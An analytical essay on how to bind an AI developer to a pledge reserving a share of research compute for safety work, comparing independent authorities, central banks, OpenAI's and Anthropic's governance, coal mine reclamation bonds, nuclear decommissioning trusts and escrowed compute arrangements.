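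The authority's powers are a separate matter from its freedom from interference. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* distinguishes goal independence, the freedom to choose the aims of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government set its goals. A developer could likewise set the safety share publicly and give the authority control over the chips needed to deliver it. An authority that can only publish criticism has neither kind of independence.

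The power to repeal the charter matters most when the authority is about to make an expensive decision. In 1956 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, threatened to change the law governing the central bank when it would not follow his wishes, but according to Hayo and Hefeker, he held back for fear of a public outcry. They also describe a model by the economist Peter Moser in which delegation is credible only if two legislative bodies can veto each other and want different things. This suggests that repealing a developer's charter should require the consent of someone who would not gain from breaking the pledge.

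Repeal can also be too difficult. Rogoff's example is Milton Friedman's proposal to write a fixed rate of money growth into the US constitution. Changes in how people make payments, which Friedman did not foresee, would have made the rule a mistake.

### The record of central banks

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen developed countries. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Independence seemed to lower inflation with little visible effect on growth or unemployment.

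Debelle and Fischer found a possible drawback to central bank independence. In industrialized countries since the early 1960s, the output lost in recessions tended to be larger where the central bank was more independent. They concluded that a central bank can be too independent.

They also questioned whether independence lowers inflation at all. A public that hates inflation may demand both an independent bank and low inflation, and might get low inflation even if the bank were not independent. Hayo and Hefeker make this their main criticism, citing European Union survey data in which public aversion to inflation correlated with low inflation at least as closely as independence did. In Japan, inflation was low even though the finance ministry strongly influenced the central bank.

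Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argues that a central bank's independence needs political defenders, and that these are banks and other financial firms rather than the public as a whole. Financial firms dislike inflation and have the political access to oppose it, so they defend the central bank when fighting inflation becomes unpopular. Posen concludes that a government that grants independence where no powerful group will defend it is unlikely to lower inflation for long.

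Later research still supports independence. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), a review of 155 central banks over 50 years found that independent ones were consistently better at controlling inflation. In *Long run inflation central bank independence matters*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli found a much larger effect in the long run than in the short run.

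The most useful evidence for designing an authority is about appointments. Bolhuis and colleagues studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 and classified each as politically motivated or not, partly by reading news reports. In countries with no politically motivated changes, people's long-term inflation expectations stayed close to the official target. Expectations were about one percentage point above it where most changes were political, and more than two points above it where political changes were the norm. Bolhuis and colleagues found no such relationship between expectations and a central bank's legal independence.

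They also compared expectations before and after individual appointments. Long-term inflation expectations rose by half a percentage point to a full point within two years when a government made a political appointment of a governor with unorthodox views, but did not change when the political appointee was orthodox. A country's attitude to inflation is unlikely to shift that quickly, so the rise is harder to explain by culture alone. However, a government that interferes with its central bank may also be changing other policies.

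An independent authority that set the share of AI research labor devoted to safety would have a harder job than a central bank. Inflation figures appear every month, and a central bank can build a record over decades. Nobody can observe the risk of an AI catastrophe directly, and the authority might face its only serious test within a single year.

### OpenAI's board and what replaced it

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal power than most proposed authorities would. It controlled the company, and its independent directors held no shares. On November 17 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered them jobs. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing capacity, and many employees expected to sell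 shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The dispute was about Altman, not compute. But the directors had the authority to order management to deliver the compute promised to the Superalignment team, and a board that could not uphold its dismissal of Altman might have struggled to enforce such an order too.

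In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, under terms OpenAI agreed to with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the change, so if the foundation had overruled the company's directors, most of its board would have been reversing decisions they had helped make.

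The committee could perhaps demand more safety work on a particular model before its release. That would give it some indirect influence over compute, but it would have to interpret its power very broadly to set the share of compute that the whole company devotes to safety. It also has the least influence over models that OpenAI uses only for its own research, which may be the most important ones at crunch time.

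OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards, but management decides whether to adopt them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove management's power to override the group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt deployment independently of the company's executives.

### Anthropic's Trust

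The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares lets them elect some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed the Trust so that they would eventually elect a majority of the board.

The Trust also has a role when Anthropic cites its rivals to justify proceeding. Version 3.0 of the company's safety policy lets Anthropic consider marginal risk, the danger its own models add to what already exists. Williams and Freund note that if a decision to proceed rests partly on this argument, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. At crunch time, managers who wanted to move chips from safety to capabilities research would probably make a similar argument. But the Trust could not use its approval of a risk report to set the safety share. It would have to do that through the directors it elects, who could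 instruct or replace the chief executive.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A public offering could make that majority harder to assemble, because thousands of small owners rarely act together, or easier, if large funds with no attachment to the mission came to hold enough votes. Anyone could also use the daily stock price to estimate what the trustees' decisions were costing. An investor or recruit who wants to know how much protection the Trust offers should first check how large a vote is needed to change it and who holds those votes.

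### Can an authority hold out?

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but employees and investors forced it to reverse the decision. They could do the same to an authority over compute. But keeping a share of the chips on safety would provoke them much less than dismissing a popular chief executive, and an authority that published its reasons would be easier to defend than a board that gave few. By crunch time, automation may also have weakened the staff's threat to resign, though not the investors' threat to withhold money.

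Posen's argument suggests that an independent authority needs powerful supporters. Financial firms defend central banks because inflation hurts them, but no industry has as clear an interest in how an AI developer divides its research compute. The closest equivalent is the group of employees who signed the open letter of July 2026, but they may not support an authority that slows down their own employer.

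Managers who can't remove the members of an authority can try to influence them or choose sympathetic replacements. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* describes a "seesaw effect" in which governments grant independence and then use appointments to regain control. It also cites a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that about 10 percent came under political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection. Members can also have political aims of their own. Hayo and Hefeker report a claim that Germany's central bank sometimes adjusted policy to help or harm the governing party, but also cite a later study that found no sign of this.

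An authority's members might choose their own successors to keep management out of the process. That would strengthen the last objection, that nobody elected the members. Hayo and Hefeker ask whether a society should entrust itself to officials who may not have the "right" preferences. Nobody elected the developer's managers either, but they at least answer to the owners.

Limiting the authority to instrument independence answers part of this objection. If the developer publicly sets the share and the authority only enforces it, the authority's members are holding the company to its own decision, but they should still be accountable for how they enforce it. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, argue that publishing information is not enough, and that somebody should be able to sanction a central bank that misses its objectives. It is difficult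 to hold members accountable for neglecting the pledge without letting management punish them for enforcing it. New Zealand's government could dismiss its central bank's governor for missing the inflation target, but Hayo and Hefeker note that he kept his job when he missed it.

### A minimal charter

The following terms would give an authority control over one number. The figures are illustrative.

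| Element | Term |
|---|---|
| Duty | At least 30 percent of research compute goes to safety once the authority declares that a published trigger has been met |
| Appointment | Five members with no stake in the company; an outside scientific body nominates two people for each seat and the company's board picks one |
| Removal | Members serve one six-year term, and only a court can remove them, for misconduct or neglect of the duty |
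| Budget | The company pays three years in advance |
| Information | The authority's own engineers can read the records of every job on the company's chips |
| Compute | The chips reserved for safety stay reserved unless the authority releases them in writing |
| Exception | Four of the five members can lower the share to 20 percent for one month and must publish their reasons |
| Repeal | The authority consents, or two thirds of stockholders vote for repeal and wait 18 months |

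The 18-month wait is likely to be longer than crunch time, so stockholders who wanted to escape the pledge would have to vote well before it began to bind. Everyone who relied on the pledge would then have 18 months to respond.

Suppose crunch time has begun and the developer has 100,000 research chips, 30,000 of them reserved for safety. On Monday, a rival releases a model that beats the developer's best. On Tuesday, the chief executive asks the authority to release 10,000 of the reserved chips for a month.

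The authority's engineers estimate how much a refusal would slow the developer. If all the other chips do capabilities research, the developer would have 70,000 chips for it instead of 80,000. By the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic, software progress would be about 6 percent slower if research labor stayed the same, and 12.5 percent slower if labor fell in proportion to the chips. Over a month, this would delay the developer by between two and four days. In Gan's scenario, that delay would lower its odds against each rival by at most about 1 percent.

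On Wednesday, the chief executive argues that the rival is careless and must not win. The members ask for evidence that the rival is more dangerous than the developer assumed when it made the pledge. She has evidence only that the rival is faster, which everyone expected of a close rival, so they refuse her request.

After the refusal, the authority has nothing further to do. The chips are already reserved, so the pledge holds unless somebody acts to break it. By contrast, OpenAI's directors in 2023 had to impose a change on a company that didn't want it.

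If the rival's model is good at finding security flaws, the members might instead agree to let the safety teams use some of the 30,000 chips to find and repair flaws in widely used software before criminals exploit them. This would respond to the release without giving any chips back to capabilities research.

On Thursday, investors say they may not pay for the next data center while the restriction lasts. The charter doesn't protect against this. Members who hold no shares and can't be reappointed have little personal reason to give in, but they may start to wonder whether the company can do any safety research next year without new chips.

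On Friday, management orders the engineers who run the data center to take the 10,000 chips anyway. The authority sees this in the job records within hours and goes to court, where even an urgent hearing may take days and an appeal could take months. Until a judge rules, the outcome depends on whether the engineers, who own shares in the company, follow the charter or their employer.

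## Mine reclamation bonds and nuclear decommissioning trusts

The authority in that example had a strong charter, but the chips were still in the developer's data center, where managers could order engineers to take them. US law reduces this weakness in two older industries, coal mining and nuclear power, by requiring financial assurance. Before starting work, a company has to provide money or a guarantee, held beyond its control, to pay for a future duty. A coal company has to restore the land after it has sold the coal, and a utility has to dismantle a radioactive reactor after it has sold its last electricity. A company that waited until then to find the money might not have it, or might choose bankruptcy over paying.

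Coal companies used to abandon mines without restoring them. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, puts spending since 1977 on restoring mines abandoned before that year at about $3.9 billion. At least $10.2 billion of work remained in 2017.

### A bond before the permit

Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a company applying for a permit to mine coal must submit a plan and timetable for mining and restoring the site. Once the regulator, usually a state agency under federal supervision, approves the application, the company must file a bond before it receives the permit. The U.S. Code's *Performance bonds* requires the bond to be large enough to complete the plan "if the work had to be performed by the regulatory authority". The work can cost the regulator more than it would cost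 the company, which already has its excavators on the site. Kentucky's method for sizing bonds left out the cost of moving equipment to and from the mine, so its bonds were sometimes too small.

The regulator has to adjust the bond when the mine expands or the expected cost changes. Under the Act, it can release 60 percent of the bond once the company has filled and regraded the pit and controlled the drainage, and more once plants are established. It keeps the rest until the company has shown that the vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in dry regions. On land that will become forest, West Virginia requires at least 500 woody plants per acre, including at least five species of tree.

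If the company doesn't finish reclaiming the mine, it forfeits the bond and the regulator uses the money to do the work. GAO counted more than 450 forfeited bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in about 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent. In the remaining 26 percent, regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough.

Most companies buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay if the mine operator does not restore the land. Surety bonds made up about 76 percent of the $10.2 billion in assurances that regulators held for coal mines in 2017. Another 12 percent was collateral, such as cash or letters of credit, and the remaining 12 percent was self-bonds, which are backed by the mining company's own finances.

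### When an operator will restore the land

A bond pays for the work if the operator disappears, and it also gives the operator a reason to do the work itself. Let C be what restoration would cost the operator, B the bond it would forfeit, and F the value of any other penalties, such as lawsuits or the refusal of future permits. An operator that cares only about money restores the land if

B + F > C

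This is the condition for deterring a broken pledge with detection almost certain, because anyone can see an unfilled pit.

Suppose, in an invented example, that restoring a mine would cost the operator $10 million and the regulator $12 million.

| Security | What the operator forfeits by leaving | Other penalties needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bond for the regulator's full cost | $12 million | None |
| Bond based on an estimate that was too low | $7 million | More than $3 million |
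| Smaller bond backed by a pool | $4 million | More than $6 million |
| Self-bond of a bankrupt operator | Little or nothing | Up to $10 million or more |

A surety bond affects a solvent operator much as a cash deposit does, because the surety company normally makes the operator repay whatever it pays out. The company also has a reason to check the operator's finances before selling the bond.

In a bond pool, each operator usually posts a fixed amount per acre, which may be less than restoration would cost, and pays a fee on every ton of coal. The fees help pay to restore sites that members abandon, so an operator that abandons a site passes part of the cost to the others. Federal regulations require such systems to give operators "a substantial economic incentive" to comply, but don't define the phrase.

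The other penalties weaken as a company runs out of mines to open, because a company that is closing down no longer needs the regulator's goodwill.

### Companies that guaranteed themselves

To qualify for self-bonding, a coal company needs a history of solvency and either a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million in fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth there. When the federal mining office wrote these rules in 1983, it noted that some companies were so financially sound that they would probably not go bankrupt.

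The rules were also hard to apply. A state might not know how much a company had self-bonded elsewhere. A subsidiary could qualify to self-bond based on its own accounts even if its parent was in financial trouble and might later drain the subsidiary's assets.

Three of the largest US coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. They held about $2 billion in self-bonds at the time, according to a federal estimate that GAO cites. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) gives a figure of $3.6 billion, based on securities filings.

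In 2015 Wyoming's regulator found that one mining company no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411 million bond. The company went bankrupt without doing so. The regulator could have stopped the mining, but it decided that the company was more likely to restore the land if it kept earning money, so it let the company continue without a valid bond. In return, the state got a priority claim to $61 million, about 15 percent of the bond amount, if the company was liquidated.

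The regulator also has a time-inconsistency problem. Before mining starts, its best plan is to threaten to close any mine without a valid bond. But once a company is failing, closing its mine cuts off the income that could pay for restoration, so the regulator would rather not carry out the threat. A company that foresees this has less reason to replace an invalid bond quickly.

In Wyoming, the operator replaced the self-bond as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after the order. By October 2017, the Interior Department reported that all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to.

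A related program had a worse result. The government let some coal companies insure themselves for the benefits they owe to miners disabled by black lung disease. GAO found that three of these companies, including Alpha, had posted $27.4 million in collateral when they went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016. That covered about 3 percent of the estimated $865 million in obligations that passed to a federal trust fund.

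The federal mining office advised states in 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds, then withdrew the advice under a new administration. GAO asked Congress in 2018 to abolish self-bonds. Coal was the only kind of mining or energy production GAO had reviewed for which federal rules still allowed them.

### Trust funds for closing reactors

A utility could pay for decommissioning a nuclear reactor before it started, over its working life or at the end, and could keep the money itself or place it with an outside party (Burns, Henderson and Pollard, 1982). Almost all utilities chose outside funds after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require "reasonable assurance" in 1988. Saving was slow at first, and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1999) estimated that closing all US commercial reactors would cost about $30 billion, of which $14 billion was still unfunded.

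The NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, the main rule on these funds, sets a minimum for each reactor. For a large pressurized-water reactor, the most common American type, it is $105 million in 1986 dollars. The company multiplies this every year by at least

0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B

L, E and B measure how much the costs of labor, energy and burying radioactive waste have risen since 1986. If labor cost four times as much as it did then, energy three times and burial ten times, the factor would be 5.19 and the minimum would be $545 million. The actual minimum for Unit 1 at Braidwood in Illinois was about $559 million at the end of 2024.

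A company can prepay for decommissioning by depositing enough money before the reactor starts. It may assume that the deposit will earn up to 2 percent a year above inflation, so a reactor that will run for 40 years and cost $559 million to decommission in today's money would need about $253 million at the outset. The company can instead pay into an outside fund each year, about $9 million in this case. It can rely on these payments alone only if regulated electricity prices or a charge that customers can't avoid will cover the cost. Otherwise it must also provide a guarantee from a surety, an insurer or a parent company, or in some cases its own guarantee based on a test of its finances.

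A surety or insurer must give 90 days' notice before ending its guarantee. If the company doesn't find an acceptable replacement within 30 days of receiving the notice, the full amount automatically goes to the decommissioning trust, and nobody has to prove that the company failed to meet an obligation.

The company can't easily withdraw money from the fund. The account must be outside its administrative control, and before decommissioning begins, the trustee must give the NRC 30 working days to object to almost any payment other than the fund's running costs. After the reactor closes, the company may use 3 percent of the minimum for planning, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It may use another 20 percent starting 90 days after the NRC receives its plan, but needs a detailed cost estimate for the site before it can spend more. For Braidwood, these limits would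 be about $17 million and then another $112 million.

Companies report on their funds every two years, and every year once the reactor is within five years of closing or has closed. If a biennial report shows a shortfall, the company must correct it before the next one is due. The NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) found that the funds for 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, and those for 23 closed reactors held $11.5 billion. It identified no shortfalls at the operating reactors.

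Individual funds vary widely in how much of the remaining work they cover. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2* (2025) shows that Crystal River 3 in Florida had $331 million for $77 million of remaining work, while Fermi 1 in Michigan had $3.1 million for $27.5 million of work. A $35 million guarantee from DTE Energy covers Fermi 1's gap, so the assurance depends on DTE's ability to pay, much as a self-bond depends on a coal company's.

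### Why the reactor money was there

Self-bonds had most of the legal protections that reactor funds have. A regulator set the amount, the company had to provide the bond before mining, and the regulator could demand more if costs rose. But nobody outside the company held money to back the bond. The comparison suggests that outside custody matters most, because without it the other protections depend on the company's ability to pay.

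Outside custody also means the regulator doesn't have to predict which companies will fail. According to GAO, the NRC generally does not use financial information in its routine oversight once it has issued a license. This would be reckless if the companies had only promised to pay. In a response to Congress, the NRC (2012) said that enough money had been available for the required work at every power reactor permanently shut down by then. The agency was defending its own system, but that is still a much better record than coal's.

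The NRC's formula may set the minimum too low. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012) compared the formula with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors and found that for five of them it covered only 57 to 76 percent of the estimated cost. A 2025 review by the accounting firm Crowe for the NRC's Office of the Inspector General found that costs exceeded estimates in 49 of 62 annual reports. This doesn't prove that the total estimates were too low, since some companies had done work earlier than planned.

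Rising share prices have hidden some of this risk. The investment consultancy Callan (2025) found that funding rose from 82.5 percent of estimated decommissioning costs in 2022 to almost 100 percent in 2024, largely because of the stock market. A crash could undo much of that gain.

Crowe also reviewed four cases in which companies had spent trust money on unrelated activities. The total was only $266,000, and NRC inspectors found all four. But the companies' reports did not describe their spending in detail, and the NRC rarely used its spot checks, so other cases may have gone undetected.

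Regulators can usually raise the amount of a bond while a company still has income. The operator of a mine on Navajo land provided another $5.7 million when the federal office asked for it. Utah's regulator got nothing when it asked for another $195,000 in 2014 from an operator that had stopped mining in 2012 and gone bankrupt in 2013.

A coal mine's original bond doesn't cover treating long-term water pollution, because regulators are not allowed to approve a mine that they expect to cause it. If the mine pollutes the water anyway, the regulator has to ask for more money late in the mine's life. Similarly, a regulator that licensed an AI developer because its systems appeared safe might never ask the developer for money in case they turned out to be unsafe.

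Operators can also delay the start of their cleanup duties. Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee complained that some coal companies leave mines idle and stall restoration to save money. An AI developer could similarly delay its promised shift to safety research by not declaring that crunch time had begun.

### A deposit for the developer's pledge

Suppose the developer in the running example deposits 10 units with an outside trustee when it makes its pledge. The trustee returns the money as the developer moves labor to safety and keeps it if the developer doesn't. Losing the deposit works like the penalty of 10 discussed earlier, so the developer keeps its pledge. Because the trustee already has the money, even a developer that became too powerful to sue would lose the deposit if it broke its pledge.

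The deposit also costs the developer 1 unit a year if it could earn 10 percentage points a year more on the money than the trustee does. After four years, this would use up the 4 units that the commitment is worth. A surety bond would tie up less money, but the developer would have to find a company willing to sell one. According to GAO, mining regulators say that sureties are best suited to short, well-defined duties that end with a predictable release. A promise to do useful safety research at an unknown date has none of these features.

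A deposit sized the way a mine regulator sizes a bond could be too small. A mine operator that leaves without restoring the site gains roughly what restoration would cost. A developer that breaks its pledge gains a better chance of winning the race, which may be worth far more than the cost of the research. If an outside team could do the promised research for 4 units, the mine regulator's method would set the deposit at 4. The developer would then get 38 by breaking the pledge and 36 by keeping it.

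The gain also grows with the prize. If the prize doubled, as in the earlier example, the deposit would have to exceed 21. Coal companies owe the money when they have little left to gain from the mine, and they may be unable to pay. A developer, by contrast, owes its safety research when it has the most to gain by diverting the labor, though it can probably still afford a larger deposit. At its rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend more on computing and infrastructure in six months than the $10.2 billion that secured American coal mines in 2017.

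A regulator might still be reluctant to enforce the demand for a larger deposit. Closing a failing mine cuts off the income that would pay for restoration, and stopping an AI developer that refused could let a less careful rival win. It would also disrupt the work of many of the people who know how to make the developer's systems safe.

The trustee would need to know when to return the money. At a reclaimed mine, an inspector can measure a slope and count trees, then come back in five years to see whether the trees are alive. Safety research has no comparable test. Records of computing use would show only that the developer had run jobs labeled as safety research. Those jobs might be relabeled capabilities work, or might have taught nobody anything. Waiting five years for better evidence would be useless if crunch time lasted one year.

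If a coal company leaves without reclaiming its mine, the regulator can also hire a contractor to do it, because the land is still there and other companies have the equipment. An outside team that took over a developer's safety research would need the developer's models, records and perhaps staff. Without them, the team might not be able to do the work at any price, and nobody could calculate how large the bond should be.

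### Saving for a date nobody knows

A utility can make up for a small fund by waiting. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* (2025) projects that Unit 1 at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania will have $415 million when it closes, against an estimated cost of $921 million. The NRC doesn't automatically consider this a shortfall, because the fund can keep growing during a decommissioning period of up to 60 years. If it grew at 2 percent a year above inflation, $415 million would take about 40 years to reach $921 million. An AI safety fund that was half full when crunch time began would not have decades to grow.

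Yearly payments also assume that the duty will come due late. Unit 4 at Vogtle in Georgia, which began operating in 2024, had only $24 million of its $549 million decommissioning minimum at the end of that year. This is reasonable for a reactor that should run until 2063, though a serious accident next year would leave a large gap. An AI developer that planned to fill its fund by 2032 would have saved very little if crunch time came in 2028. Prepayment would suit AI better, though it ties up more money.

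Even a full fund may not buy much research. The NRC's formula raises the minimum as labor and burial become more expensive, and an AI version would mostly track the price of computing. But that price could rise quickly when AI labor becomes valuable. If it rose tenfold after the last adjustment, a fund meant to pay for 10,000 AI researchers would pay for only 1,000. The trustee could reduce this risk by investing in chip companies, whose shares might rise along with demand for computing. The NRC largely bars trustees from investing in nuclear companies, but that is because those investments could lose value when reactor owners get into trouble. A trustee with chip shares would profit from a faster AI race, though, and might be less eager to slow it down.

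A fund may be unable to buy AI labor even if it has enough money. A developer that could use every chip for capabilities research might refuse an outside buyer at any reasonable price, and it might keep its best model for its own staff. The fund could then still pay human researchers and auditors, but it could not supply the promised AI labor. To guarantee that labor, the trustee would need computing capacity and a right to use the models, in addition to money.

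## Escrowed and pre-reserved compute

Escrowed compute is computing capacity that a developer sets aside now, under someone else's control, for safety research later. Unlike money in a trust fund, it can do the same work however expensive chips become. Reserving capacity without giving up control of it is cheaper but much easier to undo.

### Four ways to set chips aside

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who can switch them to safety research | What they do until then | Who can cancel |
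|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reservation | The developer or its landlord | The developer's managers | Other teams' jobs, which safety jobs can interrupt | The managers alone |
| Prepaid cloud contract | A cloud provider | A named safety team | The provider rents them to others and credits the developer | The developer and the provider together |
| Outside trustee | The trustee | The trustee, after a published trigger | The trustee rents them out | Nobody alone, if the trust is irrevocable |
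| Outside funder | The funder | The funder | The funder rents them out | The funder alone |

An internal reservation is a setting in the software that assigns jobs to chips. For example, managers might reserve 10,000 chips for the safety team and let other teams use them until the safety team wants them. This wastes no capacity, but the same managers can change the setting in an afternoon. The reservation is harder to reverse if an independent authority controls the release of the chips, although management still runs the data center.

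A developer can prepay a cloud provider for several years of computing capacity that only a named safety team may use. At crunch time, the team can start its jobs without asking anyone for a budget. But the developer employs the team's members and can disband the team. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it, and a contract that named only that team would have had no user left. The contract should therefore name an outside group that inherits the capacity if the developer disbands the team.

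The developer gives the chips to a trustee, which keeps them out of the developer's reach, much as a reactor trust does with money. The trustee installs them in a data center that the developer doesn't run. Rent from ordinary customers pays for electricity and repairs. After the trigger, the trustee ends the rentals and gives the capacity to safety researchers, who may work for the developer or for somebody else. Managers who want the chips back have to persuade the trustee or go to court, because they can't order the trustee's engineers to hand them over.

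A funder, such as a charitable foundation, can buy chips without the developer's help. Because the developer has no part in this arrangement, it can't undo it, but it also isn't committed to anything and can keep all of its own AI labor on capabilities research.

### Cotra's proposal for funders

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money was paying people's salaries, but she thought that within a few years most of it might go to renting chips or buying access to AI models. By crunch time, both could be far too expensive. She suggested holding investments that gain value when computing becomes more expensive. In the extreme case, the foundation would own chips, rent them to businesses in "peacetime", and redirect them to its own AI labor at crunch time. More modestly, it could buy shares in Nvidia or other listed companies that profit from AI.

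In an invented example, a foundation has $100 million, and renting a chip costs $2 an hour now but $20 at crunch time. If the foundation keeps cash, it can rent 5 million chip-hours at crunch time, a tenth of what it could rent today. If it buys shares that triple in value, it can rent 15 million. If it buys 2,500 chips at $40,000 each, it gets almost 22 million chip-hours a year whatever the rent, although its chips will do less work per hour than newer ones.

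If the foundation owns chips, it will also be tempted to keep renting them out. At $20 an hour, it could earn about $438 million by leaving its tenants in place for that year. Its directors might decide to spend the money on something else, perhaps for good reasons.

Lease length also affects how much compute the foundation can use. If tenants have one-year leases whose end dates are spread evenly through the year, the foundation gets only half of its capacity over a twelve-month crunch time. With one-month leases, it loses about 4 percent. Short leases probably earn less, so the foundation has to accept a lower income beforehand to have the chips when it needs them.

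### How growth dilutes an escrow

A fixed number of chips becomes a smaller share of a developer's compute as the developer grows. If the developer escrows a share s and its total compute multiplies by g every year, the share after t years is s/gᵗ. After two years, an escrow of 10 percent of today's compute would be about 1.6 percent of the total if the total grows 2.5 times a year, 1.1 percent if it triples each year, and 0.4 percent if it grows fivefold. The world's additions of AI capacity are growing at roughly the slowest of these rates.

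A larger initial deposit doesn't solve this. If compute triples each year, the developer would have to hand over 90 percent of its chips today to have 10 percent in escrow after two years. If compute grows fivefold each year, the developer would have to hand over two and a half times as many chips as it has. The escrow therefore has to be a share of total compute, with automatic top-ups as the total grows. The total must include rented capacity, or the developer could avoid top-ups by renting chips instead of buying them.

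Top-ups bring back part of the original temptation. Suppose total compute grows from 100 units to 300 and then 900. A 10 percent escrow starts at 10 units and needs top-ups of 20 and 60, so two thirds of the final amount falls due in the last year. If a shortage triples the price of a unit between the two top-ups, the second costs nine times as much as the first. The developer still spends a tenth of its budget for new capacity on each top-up, but the second takes chips when they are most useful in the race.

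In the running example, suppose the escrow is meant to supply all the promised labor, but the developer skips the last top-up. The developer has then redirected only a third of that labor. If the effects are proportional, skipping the top-up is worth 40, which is 4 more than keeping the pledge. The chips already in escrow have therefore reduced the gain from reneging by only 2 units, from 6 to 4. With fivefold growth, they would reduce it by only 1.2.

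The developer can reduce this problem by assigning future chips to the trustee when it orders them. The supplier would then send a tenth of every delivery straight to the trustee, and managers would have to stop a shipment to break the promise. Large developers already order far enough ahead for this. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and orders capacity well before it expects to use it. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. A tenth of that is about $7 billion, or 6 percent of the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from its public offering and the accompanying private share sale. The company could afford the first year's top-up, but it would still be giving up a lot of computing in a close race.

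### What chips alone do not give

To use chips for research labor, a trustee needs a model to run on them. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. A trustee with only chips can run models whose weights are public, but these may be much worse at research than the developer's own models.

Cotra acknowledged that a funder with its own chips would still need to get the latest models onto them, perhaps through deals with developers. She expects the best models to be for sale at the start of crunch time, when she thinks several companies will be closely matched and investors will want earnings. A company far ahead might instead keep its best systems secret and sell only versions good enough to beat its rivals' products.

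If she is right, an outside funder could buy access to good models when rivals are close, which is when a developer is most tempted to break its pledge. The funder could then use its chips to do some of the missing safety research, if it can afford the models. If one company is far ahead, the funder may get no access to the best models and have to depend on that company's own safety work.

If the trustee bought access to the developer's model over the internet, as ordinary customers do, it would make poor use of the escrowed chips. The model would run on the developer's computers, and the trustee's chips could only run the experiments the model designs. The developer could also slow or end the service whenever its own researchers wanted the capacity. A better contract would require the developer to put a copy of the model on the trustee's chips and supply the other things researchers need.

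| What the trustee needs | Possible contract term | Why a developer might resist |
|---|---|---|
| The newest weights | The developer installs each model within 14 days of first using it for its own research | Thieves have another site to attack |
| The right to run them | The trustee may run, examine and retrain the models for safety research without a fee | Researchers might remove safeguards, and the developer might be liable for the results |
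| Staff | Twenty of the developer's engineers work for the trustee during crunch time | It can least spare them then |
| Data | The trustee may read training records and reports of past failures | The records reveal trade secrets and may contain customers' information |
| Security clearance | The trustee's staff obtain any clearance that the government requires before crunch time | More outsiders learn about secret projects |

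The 14 days start when the developer first uses the model for its own research, because a deadline tied to public release would never apply to a model the developer kept for itself. Early delivery also limits the damage if the developer later breaks the contract, because the trustee would still have every earlier model. However, the trustee might fall behind quickly while AI research was speeding up.

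I find theft the hardest objection to dismiss. A state that stole the weights could use them without the developer's precautions, and a second site gives it another chance to steal them. The trustee could put its chips inside the developer's most secure building, but then management's engineers could again take them. A cloud provider that already runs the model for paying customers may be a better host, since the weights are there anyway.

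Staff and clearances need the longest preparation. If a background check takes four months and crunch time lasts a year, a trustee that waits for the trigger to start its checks loses a third of that year. The trustee could also rehearse by running the whole arrangement for a week every few months, to check that the engineers can install a new model and the researchers can read the data they need.

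### Three ways an escrow can fail

The developer and whoever holds the reserved capacity can agree to cancel the reservation. A cloud provider is poorly placed to refuse, because at crunch time it could resell the capacity at a high price and please a large customer. It may also own part of that customer. According to Zinner, Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic's shares after the company's offering and Google held 13.4 percent, before a small dilution from extra shares. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to lend it money for the rent, bought about $1 billion of shares. The shares that Anthropic's suppliers bought alongside the offering carry no vote on general matters, but their owners gain if Anthropic wins the race. Zinner notes that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any of them has put pressure on the company.

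An independent trustee has less reason to cancel, but it could come to depend on a developer that rents most of the trustee's chips while they aren't needed for safety research. The trustee should therefore rent to many tenants. If the trust is charitable, a US state's attorney general can usually enforce its purpose even against the trustee's wishes.

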